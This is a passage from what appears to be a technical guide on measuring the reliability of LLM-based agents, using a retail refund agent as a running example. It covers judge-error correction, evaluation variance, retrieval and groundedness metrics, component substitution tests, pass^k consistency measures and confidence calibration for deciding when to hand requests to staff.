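The correction divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The shop's judge has a J of 0.68, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of about 1.5 points in the corrected rate. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, J is 0.10 and a one-point error becomes ten points. A judge that passes everything, like the food-ordering company's automatic check, has a J of zero, and no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts. A corrected rate below zero or above 100% is also a sign that the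 estimated error rates may not fit the trials.

The labelled trials don't need the same proportion of good and bad trials as the test, so the team can collect bad trials from an earlier, weaker version of the agent. But this works only if the judge's error rates are the same on both versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that these rates can differ between models. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to the apparently confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

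The shop could make the same mistake with a new version of its agent. Suppose the new version also succeeds 84% of the time, but its wrong replies are more persuasive and the judge catches only half of them. The judge now passes 90% of trials. Correcting that figure with the judge's old error rates gives 89%, so the team wrongly concludes that the agent has improved by five percentage points. The team should label a fresh sample for each version it wants to compare.

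With a fresh random sample, the team can use a more stable method. Suppose staff pass 82% of the sample, the judge passes 85% of the same sample, and the judge passes 87% of all trials. The simplest version adds the difference between the judge's two figures to the staff's figure, giving 82 + (87 − 85) = 84%. A refined version, PPI++, gives that difference less weight when the judge is poor. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained reliable at low values of J, where the older correction failed.

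### Variation that ordinary error bars omit

Even a carefully calculated interval usually describes one judge using one prompt. A different judge, or different wording, might have given another score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls the combined uncertainty *total evaluation error*. In simplified form,

variance of the score ≈ *A*/*N* + *B*/*M* + *C*/*V* + terms for combinations

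where *N* is the number of tasks, *M* the number of judges and *V* the number of wordings. *A*, *B* and *C* measure how much results differ between tasks, judges and wordings. Adding tasks reduces *A*/*N* but has no effect on *B*/*M* or *C*/*V*.

Messing had three judges grade 141 chatbot responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with several wordings and repeated runs. The choice of judge accounted for an estimated 43.8% of the variance in the overall score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses. Wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, but its effect differed between judges, which added 12.4%.

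The cheapest design used one judge and one wording. Using three judges and three wordings reduced the standard error, the typical size of the error in the score, by 49% for nine times the cost. Running every combination of five wordings and three judges eight times reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the cheapest design. At least on this benchmark, then, repeating the same judge with the same prompt is a poor use of money.

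Messing used 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons to test whether ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value 95% of the time. Intervals based on one judge and one wording did reasonably well at 100 comparisons. At 2,000, they contained the right value only 78% of the time, because the additional data had narrowed the interval around that judge's slightly wrong answer. Intervals that allowed for the choice of judge and wording contained the right value at least 95% of the time.

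The "right value" in this simulation was the average over all three judges and five wordings, so the result does not show that the judges agreed with people. In a separate check, Messing found that averaging across judges and wordings raised agreement with human voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges rated answers from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they chose between two answers. Averaging does not remove errors that all the judges share.

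The shop could run a small version of this study by having three judges grade the same 1,000 transcripts. Suppose they pass 87%, 82% and 90% of them. The ordinary confidence interval for the first judge's score runs from 85% to 89%, which excludes both of the other scores. Correcting each score using that judge's sensitivity and specificity should bring the three closer together. If they still differ by several points, refund staff should read the transcripts on which the judges disagree.

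## Tracing failures to parts and to the interfaces between them

After correction for the judge's errors, the refund agent succeeds on about 84% of requests. That passes the shop's 80% threshold, but about 1,600 requests a day still fail, and the team can't tell from this figure alone whether to improve the retriever, the LLM or the refund tool. To find out, the team has to measure what each part does inside the running system, then change one part at a time and measure the effect on the overall success rate.

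### Measures for each part

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recall at *k* | Share of the needed passages that appear among the first *k* the retriever returns |
| Precision | Share of the retrieved text that is relevant to the request |
| Groundedness, or faithfulness | Share of the claims in a reply that the system's documents support |
| Missed refusals | Share of requests lacking the necessary evidence that the system answers anyway |
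| False refusals | Share of requests with enough evidence that the system declines to answer |
| Correct tool choice | Share of decisions in which the agent calls a suitable tool, or rightly calls none |
| Correct arguments | Share of calls to a suitable tool in which every detail is right |

When each request needs only one policy passage, its recall is 0 or 1, and average recall is the share of requests for which the retriever found the passage. But some requests need more, such as a refund for part of a bundle bought with a voucher, which depends on two rules. A retriever that finds only one of them has a recall of 50%, although the agent can't settle the claim. The shop should therefore count a request as "found" only when the retriever returns every passage the request needs.

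Returning more passages can raise recall but usually lowers precision. In an example from *AI Assurance* (2026), a financial assistant retrieves five documents, of which two are directly relevant, so precision is 40%. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) favors recall, partly because precision counted in words is bound to be low when the answer is short. If the answer is a ten-word rule inside a 200-word passage, precision is 5% even when the retriever returns exactly the right passage.

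A popular score called "context precision" depends only on how high the useful passages rank, according to *ragR* (2026), so irrelevant passages below the last useful one have no effect. A retriever that returns the damaged-goods rule first and nine irrelevant passages after it gets a perfect score, even though 90% of the passages the LLM receives are irrelevant.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the usual formula for groundedness:

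groundedness = claims that the documents support / all claims in the answer

Suppose the agent replies that damaged goods qualify for a full refund, that the customer reported the damage in time, that it has refunded $40, and that the money will arrive within two working days. The policy page, the order record and the refund tool's result support the first three claims. Nothing supports the fourth, so groundedness is 75%. A grounded reply can still be wrong, because the agent may repeat an expired rule if the index contains last year's policy. An LLM usually checks the claims, so the judge errors described in the previous section also affect groundedness scores.

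"Refusal" here means declining to answer for lack of evidence. For the refund agent, that means handing the case to staff, not denying a refund because the policy forbids it. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered questions that leading models could answer, or the accompanying documents, for example by removing a key fact or adding a contradiction. The best model refused correctly in 73.0% of cases with a single document and 47.4% with several. A refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason, so these figures understate how often models noticed that something was wrong. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. Newer models may do better, but a team still needs to measure both missed and unnecessary refusals, because a system could avoid missing any by refusing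 every question.

To measure refusals, the team needs requests whose evidence is missing. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, made such requests from 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, the LLM received the right passage among nine irrelevant ones in one version, and ten irrelevant passages in another. They kept out every other passage on the same topic, since one might have contained the answer. They chose the irrelevant passages at random, by keyword search or by similarity of meaning. Passages from a search look more relevant than random ones, so they are closer to what a real retriever returns when it fails to find the right one.

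Tool choice and tool arguments should be scored separately because they can go wrong independently. Suppose 100 tasks require a refund, and the agent calls the refund tool in 97 of them, once with the wrong amount. Its tool choice is correct in 97% of tasks, and its arguments are correct in 96 of 97 calls, or 99%. If the shop allows only 1 wrong refund per 1,000 requests, that error rate is still too high. When 85% of requests call for a refund, one wrong amount per 100 refund tasks would produce more than eight wrong refunds per 1,000 requests. The team should also check tool calls against the input the LLM received. If the LLM refuses a refund the customer was due because the retriever sent it the wrong rule, its choice was correct for that input, and the error came from the retriever.

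### Groundedness in real search products

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement of groundedness in a public product. AI Overviews are the written answers, with links to sources, that Google places above its search results. Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. An LLM split these into single factual claims and then compared 98,020 claims with the text of the pages each overview cited.

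| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Not mentioned on any cited page | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

About 11% of claims were therefore unsupported, and 42% of overviews had no unsupported claims. Two people checked 100 of the LLM's verdicts and agreed with 98. The larger uncertainty comes from pages the software couldn't read, such as social media posts. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. It might be lower still, because some weather forecasts and school-closure notices had changed by the time the software collected the pages.

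Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a very different result from the same product. They sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with a citation (95% interval 45% to 69%). In Xu and colleagues' sample, 94.8% of health claims were supported.

Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Agnoli and colleagues used long questions from a medical benchmark, while Xu and colleagues used trending queries. Agnoli and colleagues also compared each statement only with the pages cited for it, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview. The two studies used different checking models as well. Agnoli and colleagues corrected their raw figure of 47.1% because their model was stricter than people. A groundedness score is hard to interpret without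 knowing how the tester split the claims, which documents counted as evidence and what checked the claims against them. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of several companies' search and research products, found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems.

Groundedness can also fall as correctness rises. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the company Oumi found that AI Overviews became more accurate with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56%.

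Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's statements matched their sources and how well the overview scored against doctors' criteria. Overviews without any citations scored about the same as the rest. The researchers suggest that the sources may be out of date, that the model may rely on what it learned in training, or that the system may write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. To tell which explanation was right, they would have needed to compare the same model's answers with and without retrieval, which they couldn't do from outside the product. The company that runs the system can do this easily.

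### Replacing a part with a perfect one

The shop can start by sorting a day's requests by whether the retriever found the right policy. The retriever finds it in 85% of requests, down from 95% when tested alone, because testers wrote clearer queries than customers do. The agent answers correctly in 95% of the requests where the retriever found the policy and in 20% of the rest.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
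|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever found the policy | 8,075 | 425 | 8,500 |
| Retriever missed the policy | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Total | 8,375 | 1,625 | 10,000 |

The success rate is 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 20% = 83.75%, or about 84%. The table also shows 300 correct answers that the agent gave without the right policy. It may have guessed them from other shops' usual policies, and those guesses could become wrong if this shop changed its rules.

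*RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) sorted answers to medical questions in a similar way, by whether the retriever had found the answer and whether the LLM's response appeared to follow the retrieved text. It classed 33.9% of responses as "lucky guesses", in which the retriever missed the answer but the response still seemed to follow the retrieved text. The models were small and the test had only 59 questions, so the exact share matters less than the warning that a system's accuracy can hide failed searches.

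The table doesn't quite show what a better retriever would gain, because the LLM might have failed on some of the 1,500 requests anyway. To find out, the team replaces the retriever with a perfect one:

1. For each task, a member of the refund staff marks the policy passages that the agent needs.
2. The team runs the agent normally.
3. The team runs it again on the same tasks, but passes the marked passages to the LLM in place of whatever the retriever returns. The model, prompts, tools and starting records stay the same.
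4. The team compares the two success rates, using several trials of each task.

The refund agent succeeds on 95% of requests when it is given perfect documents, so retrieval errors lower its success rate by about 11 percentage points and errors in later steps lower it by five. The retriever missed the policy in 1,200 failed requests a day, or 12 points, but fixing it would recover only about 11 because the LLM would still get some of those requests wrong.

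Marking the passages is the expensive step. At three minutes a task, 1,000 tasks would take 50 hours, although the team could reuse the marks until the policy changed. The second run also costs as much as the first. Rerunning only the failed tasks would be cheaper, but some would succeed the second time by chance, and the team would wrongly credit the improvement to the new documents. The team would also miss any tasks that the change had broken. Rerunning a random sample of all tasks is a better way to save money.

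A team can supply "perfect documents" in two ways. It can add the missing passage to the ones the retriever returned, which measures how much low recall hurts the answers. Or it can supply only the right passage, which also removes the irrelevant text. If the answers are better with only the right passage, the irrelevant text is making the LLM perform worse, and a retriever that returned fewer passages might help.

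The same approach works for other parts. Refund staff can stand in for a perfect LLM by deciding each case using only what the retriever returned. The team can test the refund tool's contribution by replacing it with a simulated tool that carries out every valid call correctly.

### Why the gains need not add up

If all the errors after retrieval come from the LLM, a perfect LLM would always be right when it had the policy, but would still be right only 20% of the time when it didn't.

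| Retriever | LLM | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 83.75% |
| Perfect | Real | 95% |
| Real | Perfect | 88% |
| Perfect | Perfect | 100% |

Fixing the retriever alone gains 11.25 points and fixing the LLM alone gains 4.25, for a sum of 15.5. Fixing both gains 16.25. The extra 0.75 points come from 75 requests a day that need both repairs.

How much blame each part gets also depends on which one the team fixes first. If the team starts with the retriever, retrieval accounts for 11.25 points and the LLM for 5. If it starts with the LLM, the LLM accounts for 4.25 points and retrieval for 12. Neither division is more correct, so a report that gives one should mention which part the team fixed first.

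Repairs to the same fault overlap. Suppose a clearer search query would recover eight points and an additional keyword search would recover seven. Together they can't recover 15, because only about 11 are lost to retrieval. The team should therefore test planned repairs together before promising the combined gain.

### The decomposition tax

Some failures belong to an interface more than to either of the parts it connects. Suppose the shop split the LLM's work into two calls, with the first summarising the customer's message and the second deciding on the refund. A customer writes that the lamp arrived safely but broke when a neighbour dropped it. The first call passes on "broken lamp, order 4417, wants $40", and the second approves the refund. The decision is right given the summary, which is accurate but omits the important fact that the lamp broke after it arrived.

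Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured this kind of loss in mathematics problems. In their main pipeline, four LLM calls, or stages, work in sequence. The first lists the quantities in the problem and what the problem asks for, a later one does the calculation, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format. Bu and colleagues ran each pipeline in two ways. In the strict version, each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output. In the full version, it also saw the original problem. The model, the stages, their prompts and the limit on output length were the same in both. The "decomposition tax" is the difference in accuracy:

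tax = accuracy of the full version − accuracy of the strict version

They tested 21 models on 200 word problems with awkward numbers from GSM-Hard and 200 competition problems from MATH-500. Gemma-3-12B had the largest tax in the main comparison, 40.5 percentage points, solving 15.0% of the MATH-500 problems in the strict version and 55.5% in the full one. The newer gemma-4-12B lost 37 points. Of the 20 models that ran the four-stage pipeline, 17 had a clearly positive tax on the competition problems and 16 had one on the word problems.

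The full version gives each stage more text to read, so the extra length itself might have helped. To check, Bu and colleagues gave three models a placebo, a repeat of the problem with all but at most one of its words replaced by blanks. This kept the layout and at least 60% of the additional tokens. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point, so the placebo recovered none of the lost accuracy. Showing half of the words recovered almost none either, perhaps because half a problem is rarely enough to solve it. The placebo test used only GSM-Hard, so it does not check the 40.5-point result from MATH-500. Bu and colleagues also did not test whether the strict version would improve if it could spend the same number of tokens on more reasoning.

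In a three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues varied a single instruction, which told one stage what to pass on and in what form. Its wording had a large effect. The table gives the tax for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in percentage points.

| What the stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| The quantities, the question and the relationships between quantities | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| The quantities and the question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

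Dropping the relationships added 7 points to the tax, and switching from prose to a list added 2.5. Doing both added 32, so these two changes interact more strongly than those in the refund example. A list of numbers without their relationships may not give the next stage enough information to reconstruct the problem. When the output had to be a list, also asking for the relationships reduced the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500.

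Bu and colleagues then tested where a repair helps most. They built a pipeline that lost information only between its second and third stages, and showed the original problem again to one stage at a time. For gemma-3-12B, showing it to the second stage, before the loss, lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Showing it to the third stage, after the loss, raised accuracy by 23.5 points, almost as much as the 25 points gained by showing it to every stage. Repairing after the loss worked better than repairing before it for all seven models on both sets of problems. This makes sense because a better-informed second stage still had to pass its output through the same narrow instruction.

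Bu and colleagues also proposed a more ambitious rule for predicting which stage would suffer from a condensed message, but it failed. They expected a loss at a stage that could only write down expressions, and none at a stage that could reason step by step and so work out what was missing. They fixed their predictions before running two new pipelines on four models. In the pipeline that compared the two kinds of stage directly, the reasoning stage lost more with every model. For gemma-3-12B, showing the problem again raised accuracy by 46 points at the reasoning stage and by 9 at the other. A team therefore can't reliably tell from the prompts which interface reduces accuracy. It has to restore the missing information at each stage in turn and measure the change.

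These losses may differ in size in other products. The models all had open weights and between 1 billion and 24 billion parameters, making them much smaller than the leading commercial models. Both sets of problems were mathematical, and the loss was smaller in all four comparisons with a simple letter puzzle. The interfaces were also deliberately narrow, since the prompts told later stages that they did not have the original problem. Many products pass the whole conversation along and would lose less. The study began as a test of a different idea, and Bu and colleagues wrote down the full grouping of their statistical tests only after the experiments. This matters little for a gap of 40 points but more for the smaller effects.

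Even with the repair, the pipelines usually did worse than a single call to the same model, by seven points on average. A single call to gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of the problems on MATH-500. A team should therefore check whether it needs an interface before repairing it.

### Well-formed output from poor evidence

Ordinary software often checks an interface by checking the format of the data that crosses it. In the refund agent, code can confirm that a tool call contains an order number and an amount. But the call "refund order 4417, amount $40" passes that check even if the LLM read a version of the damaged-goods rule that was cut off before an exception.

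*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) tested how worse evidence affects the format and content of a pipeline's output. The pipeline used the model GLM-5.2 in three stages: deciding on a consumer's financial complaint, auditing the decision, and handling escalation. Each of 60 cases appeared in four versions, with the evidence intact, compressed, partly missing or contradictory.

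The share of outputs that software could read rose from 42–52% with intact evidence to 53–88% with damaged evidence, depending on the stage. The share that counted as successful fell from 42–52% to zero. A team that monitored only the format would have concluded that the system was improving.

The drop to zero is less dramatic than it looks, because an output counted as successful only if it was readable and the model itself had marked the case as valid. The model marked the case as valid in every readable output based on intact evidence and in none based on damaged evidence. It may often have been right to report that it couldn't reach a valid decision, but no person checked. The improvement in format is also uncertain, because the baseline was so poor and three of the nine comparisons were consistent with no change. Rahman ran the experiment once, with one model.

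The audit stage flagged a problem in all 141 of its readable outputs based on damaged evidence, but none of the 112 readable outputs from the later escalation stage counted as a recovery. Detecting that a passage is missing doesn't restore it, so if the refund agent detects an incomplete rule, it needs a way to search again or hand the case to staff. The team should test that route separately.

### When the blame is hard to divide

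Substitution works best when information flows in one direction and each part has a clearly correct output. Many agents don't work that way. If the LLM writes its own search query, reads the results and searches again, it may miss a policy because the query was poor, the retriever failed or it stopped searching too soon. Supplying the right passage at the start removes all three possible causes, so any improvement can't be credited to the retriever alone.

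In other cases there is no perfect part to substitute. The policy may not cover a customer's situation, or two experienced employees may choose different passages. The replacement can also change how the next part behaves. If the team has tuned the LLM's prompt to the retriever's long, untidy results, the LLM may do worse when given one neat paragraph. The test would then underestimate how much performance the system loses because of retrieval.

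For these systems, the team can read transcripts of failed trials and look for the first error, meaning the earliest step where a competent person with the same information would have acted differently and that no later step corrected. This error is often far from the visible failure, as it was in the multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined. For example, a reader who starts from an incorrect refund at the end of a transcript may blame the refund tool for carrying out a wrong decision made ten steps earlier.

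Suppose the team reads 50 of the refund agent's failed trials, chosen at random, and finds that the LLM lacked the right policy in 37 of them. That agrees with the day's figures, in which 1,200 of 1,625 failures followed a missed policy. But the transcripts show different causes:

| First error | Trials | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The code sent the customer's whole message, about several problems, as one search query | 20 | Split the message into separate queries |
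| The policy page was not in the index | 11 | Rebuild the index |
| The customer and the policy page used different words | 6 | Improve the retriever |

The substitution test would have attributed all 37 failures to retrieval, although a better retriever was the obvious repair for only six. In 20 of them, the fault lay at the interface, since the retriever searched for exactly what it received. Substitution helps estimate how many failures a group of faults causes, but developers can see what to change by reading the transcripts.

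Readers can disagree about where a trial first went wrong, and knowing how it ended makes an early mistake look more obvious than it was, so two people should classify the same transcripts separately and compare results. They should also read some successful trials. An error that appears just as often in successes as in failures is probably harmless, and some successes will turn out to be guesses, as when the agent guessed 300 a day without the right policy.

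The team can test its diagnosis by restoring the trial to the moment before the suspected error, correcting the error, and running the agent from there several times. If the agent usually succeeds, the error contributed to the failure. If it still fails, there is probably another fault later in the trial that the first one had hidden.

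## Measuring consistency, tolerance of changed conditions and confidence

An agent that succeeds on 84% of requests may fail on the same 16% every time, or on different ones each time it runs. The team can identify consistent failures and send those requests to staff. Unpredictable failures are harder to deal with, unless the agent tends to be less confident when it fails. To tell which kind of failure the agent has, the team needs to run repeated trials, deliberately change the conditions, and record how confident the agent was.

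### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* trials of a task succeeds. *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* succeed. Testers average both across tasks. Programmers were already using pass@k to test code generation. *τ-bench* later introduced pass^k for work such as customer service.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of trials. One always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every task.

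| | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Variable agent | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

The variable agent's pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵.

pass@k suits work in which something can cheaply pick out a good attempt, as when a program either passes its tests or doesn't, or when staff choose the best of five drafts. pass^k suits work in which every attempt takes effect. The refund agent can't pay five times and keep the correct payment.

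At the shop's volume, both agents would give 8,000 customers a day the right result, but they differ in which customers get the wrong one. The steady agent might fail every voucher return and nothing else, so the team could fix that fault or route voucher returns to staff. The variable agent would refund one broken lamp and refuse the next. Rabanser and colleagues point out that treating two customers differently in the same circumstances could damage a company's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

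When an agent's decisions vary between attempts, a customer it wrongly refused can write again and will probably succeed, but so can a fraudster. If the agent rejects an invalid claim 80% of the time, someone who submits it five times has a 67% chance of being paid at least once. For requests the agent should refuse, the team should therefore track 1 − pass^k, the probability that the agent wrongly accepts at least one of k attempts.

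To estimate the two measures, the team runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. If the lamp task succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, the estimate of pass^5 is C(8, 5) / C(10, 5) = 56 / 252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power gives 33%, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average, because overestimating a success rate raises its fifth power by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. With either method, ten trials provide little information about one task, and the estimate is useful only when averaged over many tasks.

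Real agents are neither perfectly consistent nor equally likely to succeed at every task. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of trials on the retail tasks of τ-bench, but its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding in all eight trials of a task, was about 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 61% if the agent always succeeded or always failed at any given task, and about 2% if it had the same chance of success at every task.

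### Consistency of results, steps and costs

pass^k falls when an agent becomes less capable, even if it fails in a perfectly predictable way. Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures that would separate reliability from accuracy, and they defined twelve. Four cover consistency, three cover changed conditions, three cover confidence and two cover broken rules. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

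*Outcome consistency* uses *p*, the share of a task's runs that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five end the same way, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Over many runs, the steady agent scores 1 and the variable agent 0.36. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

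Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an early version of the formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same result, so a four-to-one split scored no better than an even split. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the research team corrected it.

Even the corrected formula overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and are sometimes lopsided. The formula is fine for describing observed runs, which is what the Princeton team wanted to do. A team that wants to predict future behaviour can remove the bias by replacing a score *C* from five runs with (5*C* − 1)/4.

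Two further measures compare the steps an agent takes. The first looks at the mix of actions. For each pair of runs, *p* and *q* are the shares of each type of action and *m* is their average. The gap between the two runs is their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The score is 1 minus the average over all pairs.

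The second measure compares the sequence of actions. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's, divides by the length of the longer list, averages the result over pairs of runs, and subtracts that average from 1. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, searches the policy, pays and replies. In another run it searches the policy first. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the first score is 1. Turning one list into the other takes two substitutions out of four actions, so the second score is 0.5. This difference is harmless for a refund, but it matters more to a company whose auditors have to follow what the agent did. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving these measures out where variety is welcome.

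*Resource consistency* covers cost, time and the number of calls. For each, the tester divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean, then averages the results to get *v*. The score is e^(−*v*). If cost is the only resource counted, and a request costs 10 cents on average with a standard deviation of 2 cents, the score is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82.

### Changed conditions and broken rules

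For tolerance of changed conditions, Rabanser and colleagues use one formula three times:

robustness = success rate under the changed conditions / normal success rate

with any result above 1 counted as 1. The changed conditions are:

- *Faults:* some tool calls time out, return an error or return incomplete data.
- *Formats:* the same data arrives in another form, such as "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00" or "flightNumber" for "flight_number".
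- *Rewording:* the request keeps its meaning but arrives with typos, abbreviations or sentence fragments.

If the refund agent's success rate falls from 84% to 79.8% when customers write carelessly, its rewording score is the ratio of the two rates, 0.95. This score doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same tasks. If rewording makes it fail on a different 16% of tasks, the success rate stays at 84% and the score is a perfect 1.

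The last two measures divide the safety score described earlier into its parts. *Compliance* is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule. *Harm severity* covers only the tasks in which it breaks one, and is 1 minus the average weight of the worst violation in each. An agent that breaks a rule in 20 of 1,000 tasks, with an average weight of 0.4, scores 0.98 for compliance and 0.6 for harm severity.

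The study's severity weights may not suit other systems. An LLM judge rates each error from 0 to 10, with instructions to rate the exposure of personal information between 6 and 8. Ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 count as medium severity, with a weight of 0.5. The shop rated the disclosure of a customer's address as high severity, so it would need its own scale.

### Three measures of confidence

If an agent's confidence helps predict whether its work is correct, the shop can let it handle the requests where its confidence is high and send the rest to staff. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent finish its work and then rate, from 0 to 100, how likely that work was to be correct. This method is crude, but providers of leading models generally don't expose the models' internal probabilities, and a separate judge adds cost and delay.

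Suppose the refund agent rates itself on six requests:

| Request | Confidence | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lamp | 98% | Right | 0.00 |
| Parcel never arrived | 94% | Right | 0.00 |
| Claim after 43 days | 90% | Wrong | 0.81 |
| Wrong colour | 86% | Right | 0.02 |
| Part of a bundle | 60% | Right | 0.16 |
| Two orders in one message | 40% | Wrong | 0.16 |

*Calibration error* is the gap between confidence and success rate. The tester groups trials with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of trials in its group. The top four requests have an average confidence of 92% and a success rate of 75%, a gap of 17 points. The bottom two have an average confidence and a success rate of 50%, so there is no gap. The calibration error is 4/6 × 0.17 + 2/6 × 0, or 0.11.

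*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks successes above failures. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties usually counted as half. Here, four successes and two failures make eight pairs. The success had the higher confidence in six of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A random ranking gives 0.5.

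The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The last column adds up to 1.15, and dividing by six gives a score of 0.19. One confident mistake accounts for 70% of the total. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the calibration error and the Brier score from 1 so that higher numbers are better, which would give this agent 0.89 and 0.81.

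An agent's confidence can be well calibrated without ranking its successes above its failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of requests and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which requests it got wrong. Conversely, an agent that reports 60% confidence on every success and 20% on every failure is badly calibrated, but it ranks every success above every failure.

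The Brier score needs a baseline because it depends on the agent's accuracy as well as on how informative its confidence reports are. An agent that succeeds on 80% of requests and always reports 80% confidence gets 0.84 on the scale where higher is better, and one with the same success rate that always reports 100% gets 0.80. Both report the same confidence for every request, so their reports can't help the shop tell which requests are more likely to fail.

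### Choosing when to hand a request to staff

The shop can set a cut-off and send every request below it to a member of staff. With invented figures that start from the day described earlier, when the agent got 1,625 of 10,000 requests wrong, the choice might look like this:

| Cut-off | Agent handles | Right | Wrong | Error rate | Staff handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 8,375 | 1,625 | 16% | 0 |
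| 50% | 9,400 | 8,175 | 1,225 | 13% | 600 |
| 70% | 8,500 | 7,650 | 850 | 10% | 1,500 |
| 90% | 6,000 | 5,700 | 300 | 5% | 4,000 |

Each increase in the cut-off prevents more mistakes, but staff must handle more requests for each mistake avoided. Going from no cut-off to 50% prevents 400 mistakes and sends staff 600 requests, or 1.5 for each mistake avoided. Going from 70% to 90% prevents another 550 mistakes and sends staff 2,500 more requests, or about 4.5 for each. At three minutes a request, the highest cut-off would take 200 hours of staff time a day.

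The cut-off also affects whether the agent meets the shop's threshold of 80% of requests resolved correctly, because a request that the agent could have settled but handed over doesn't count as resolved. The agent resolves 81.75% of requests correctly with a cut-off of 50% but only 76.5% with a cut-off of 70%, although it makes fewer mistakes with the higher cut-off. The shop might well prefer the 70% cut-off, in which case it needs a different threshold.

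A ranking is enough for this purpose if the shop picks the cut-off from its own test results. It could send the 15% of requests with the lowest confidence scores to staff, even if answers scored at 70% were not right 70% of the time. Calibration matters when someone treats the score as a probability. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a software team lets an agent block any code change when it is more than 85% sure it has found a bug. Its predictions at 90% confidence are right 55% of the time, so it blocks dozens of good changes.

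The study's agents rated their confidence after finishing the task, but by then the refund agent would already have paid the customer. The shop needs a rating before the refund tool runs, and should measure how well that earlier rating predicts success.

### Confidence after a failed search

An LLM can be confident in a wrong answer when the retriever has failed. The retriever always returns something, and the LLM's input may contain no sign that a better passage exists. If the closest match is last year's returns policy, the LLM can read and apply it correctly and report 95% confidence.

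Asking an agent about errors may not help it judge how confident to be. In their confidence question for customer service, Rabanser and colleagues prompted the agent to consider errors during the run, whether it completed the necessary steps, and how reliable its information was. A silent retrieval failure produces no error and blocks no step, so only the question about reliability could expose it, and the agent has little evidence for answering that. Rabanser and colleagues also describe an agent that treats a failed search as proof that there was nothing to find. Air Canada's chatbot, whatever technology it used, gave wrong advice on bereavement fares without any sign of uncertainty.

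Overall calibration can hide this problem. The refund agent is right in 95% of requests when the retriever finds the policy and in 20% when it doesn't. If it reports 90% confidence in both cases, its confidence exceeds its success rate by only about six points across all requests. In the 15% of requests where the retriever missed the policy, the gap is 70 points.

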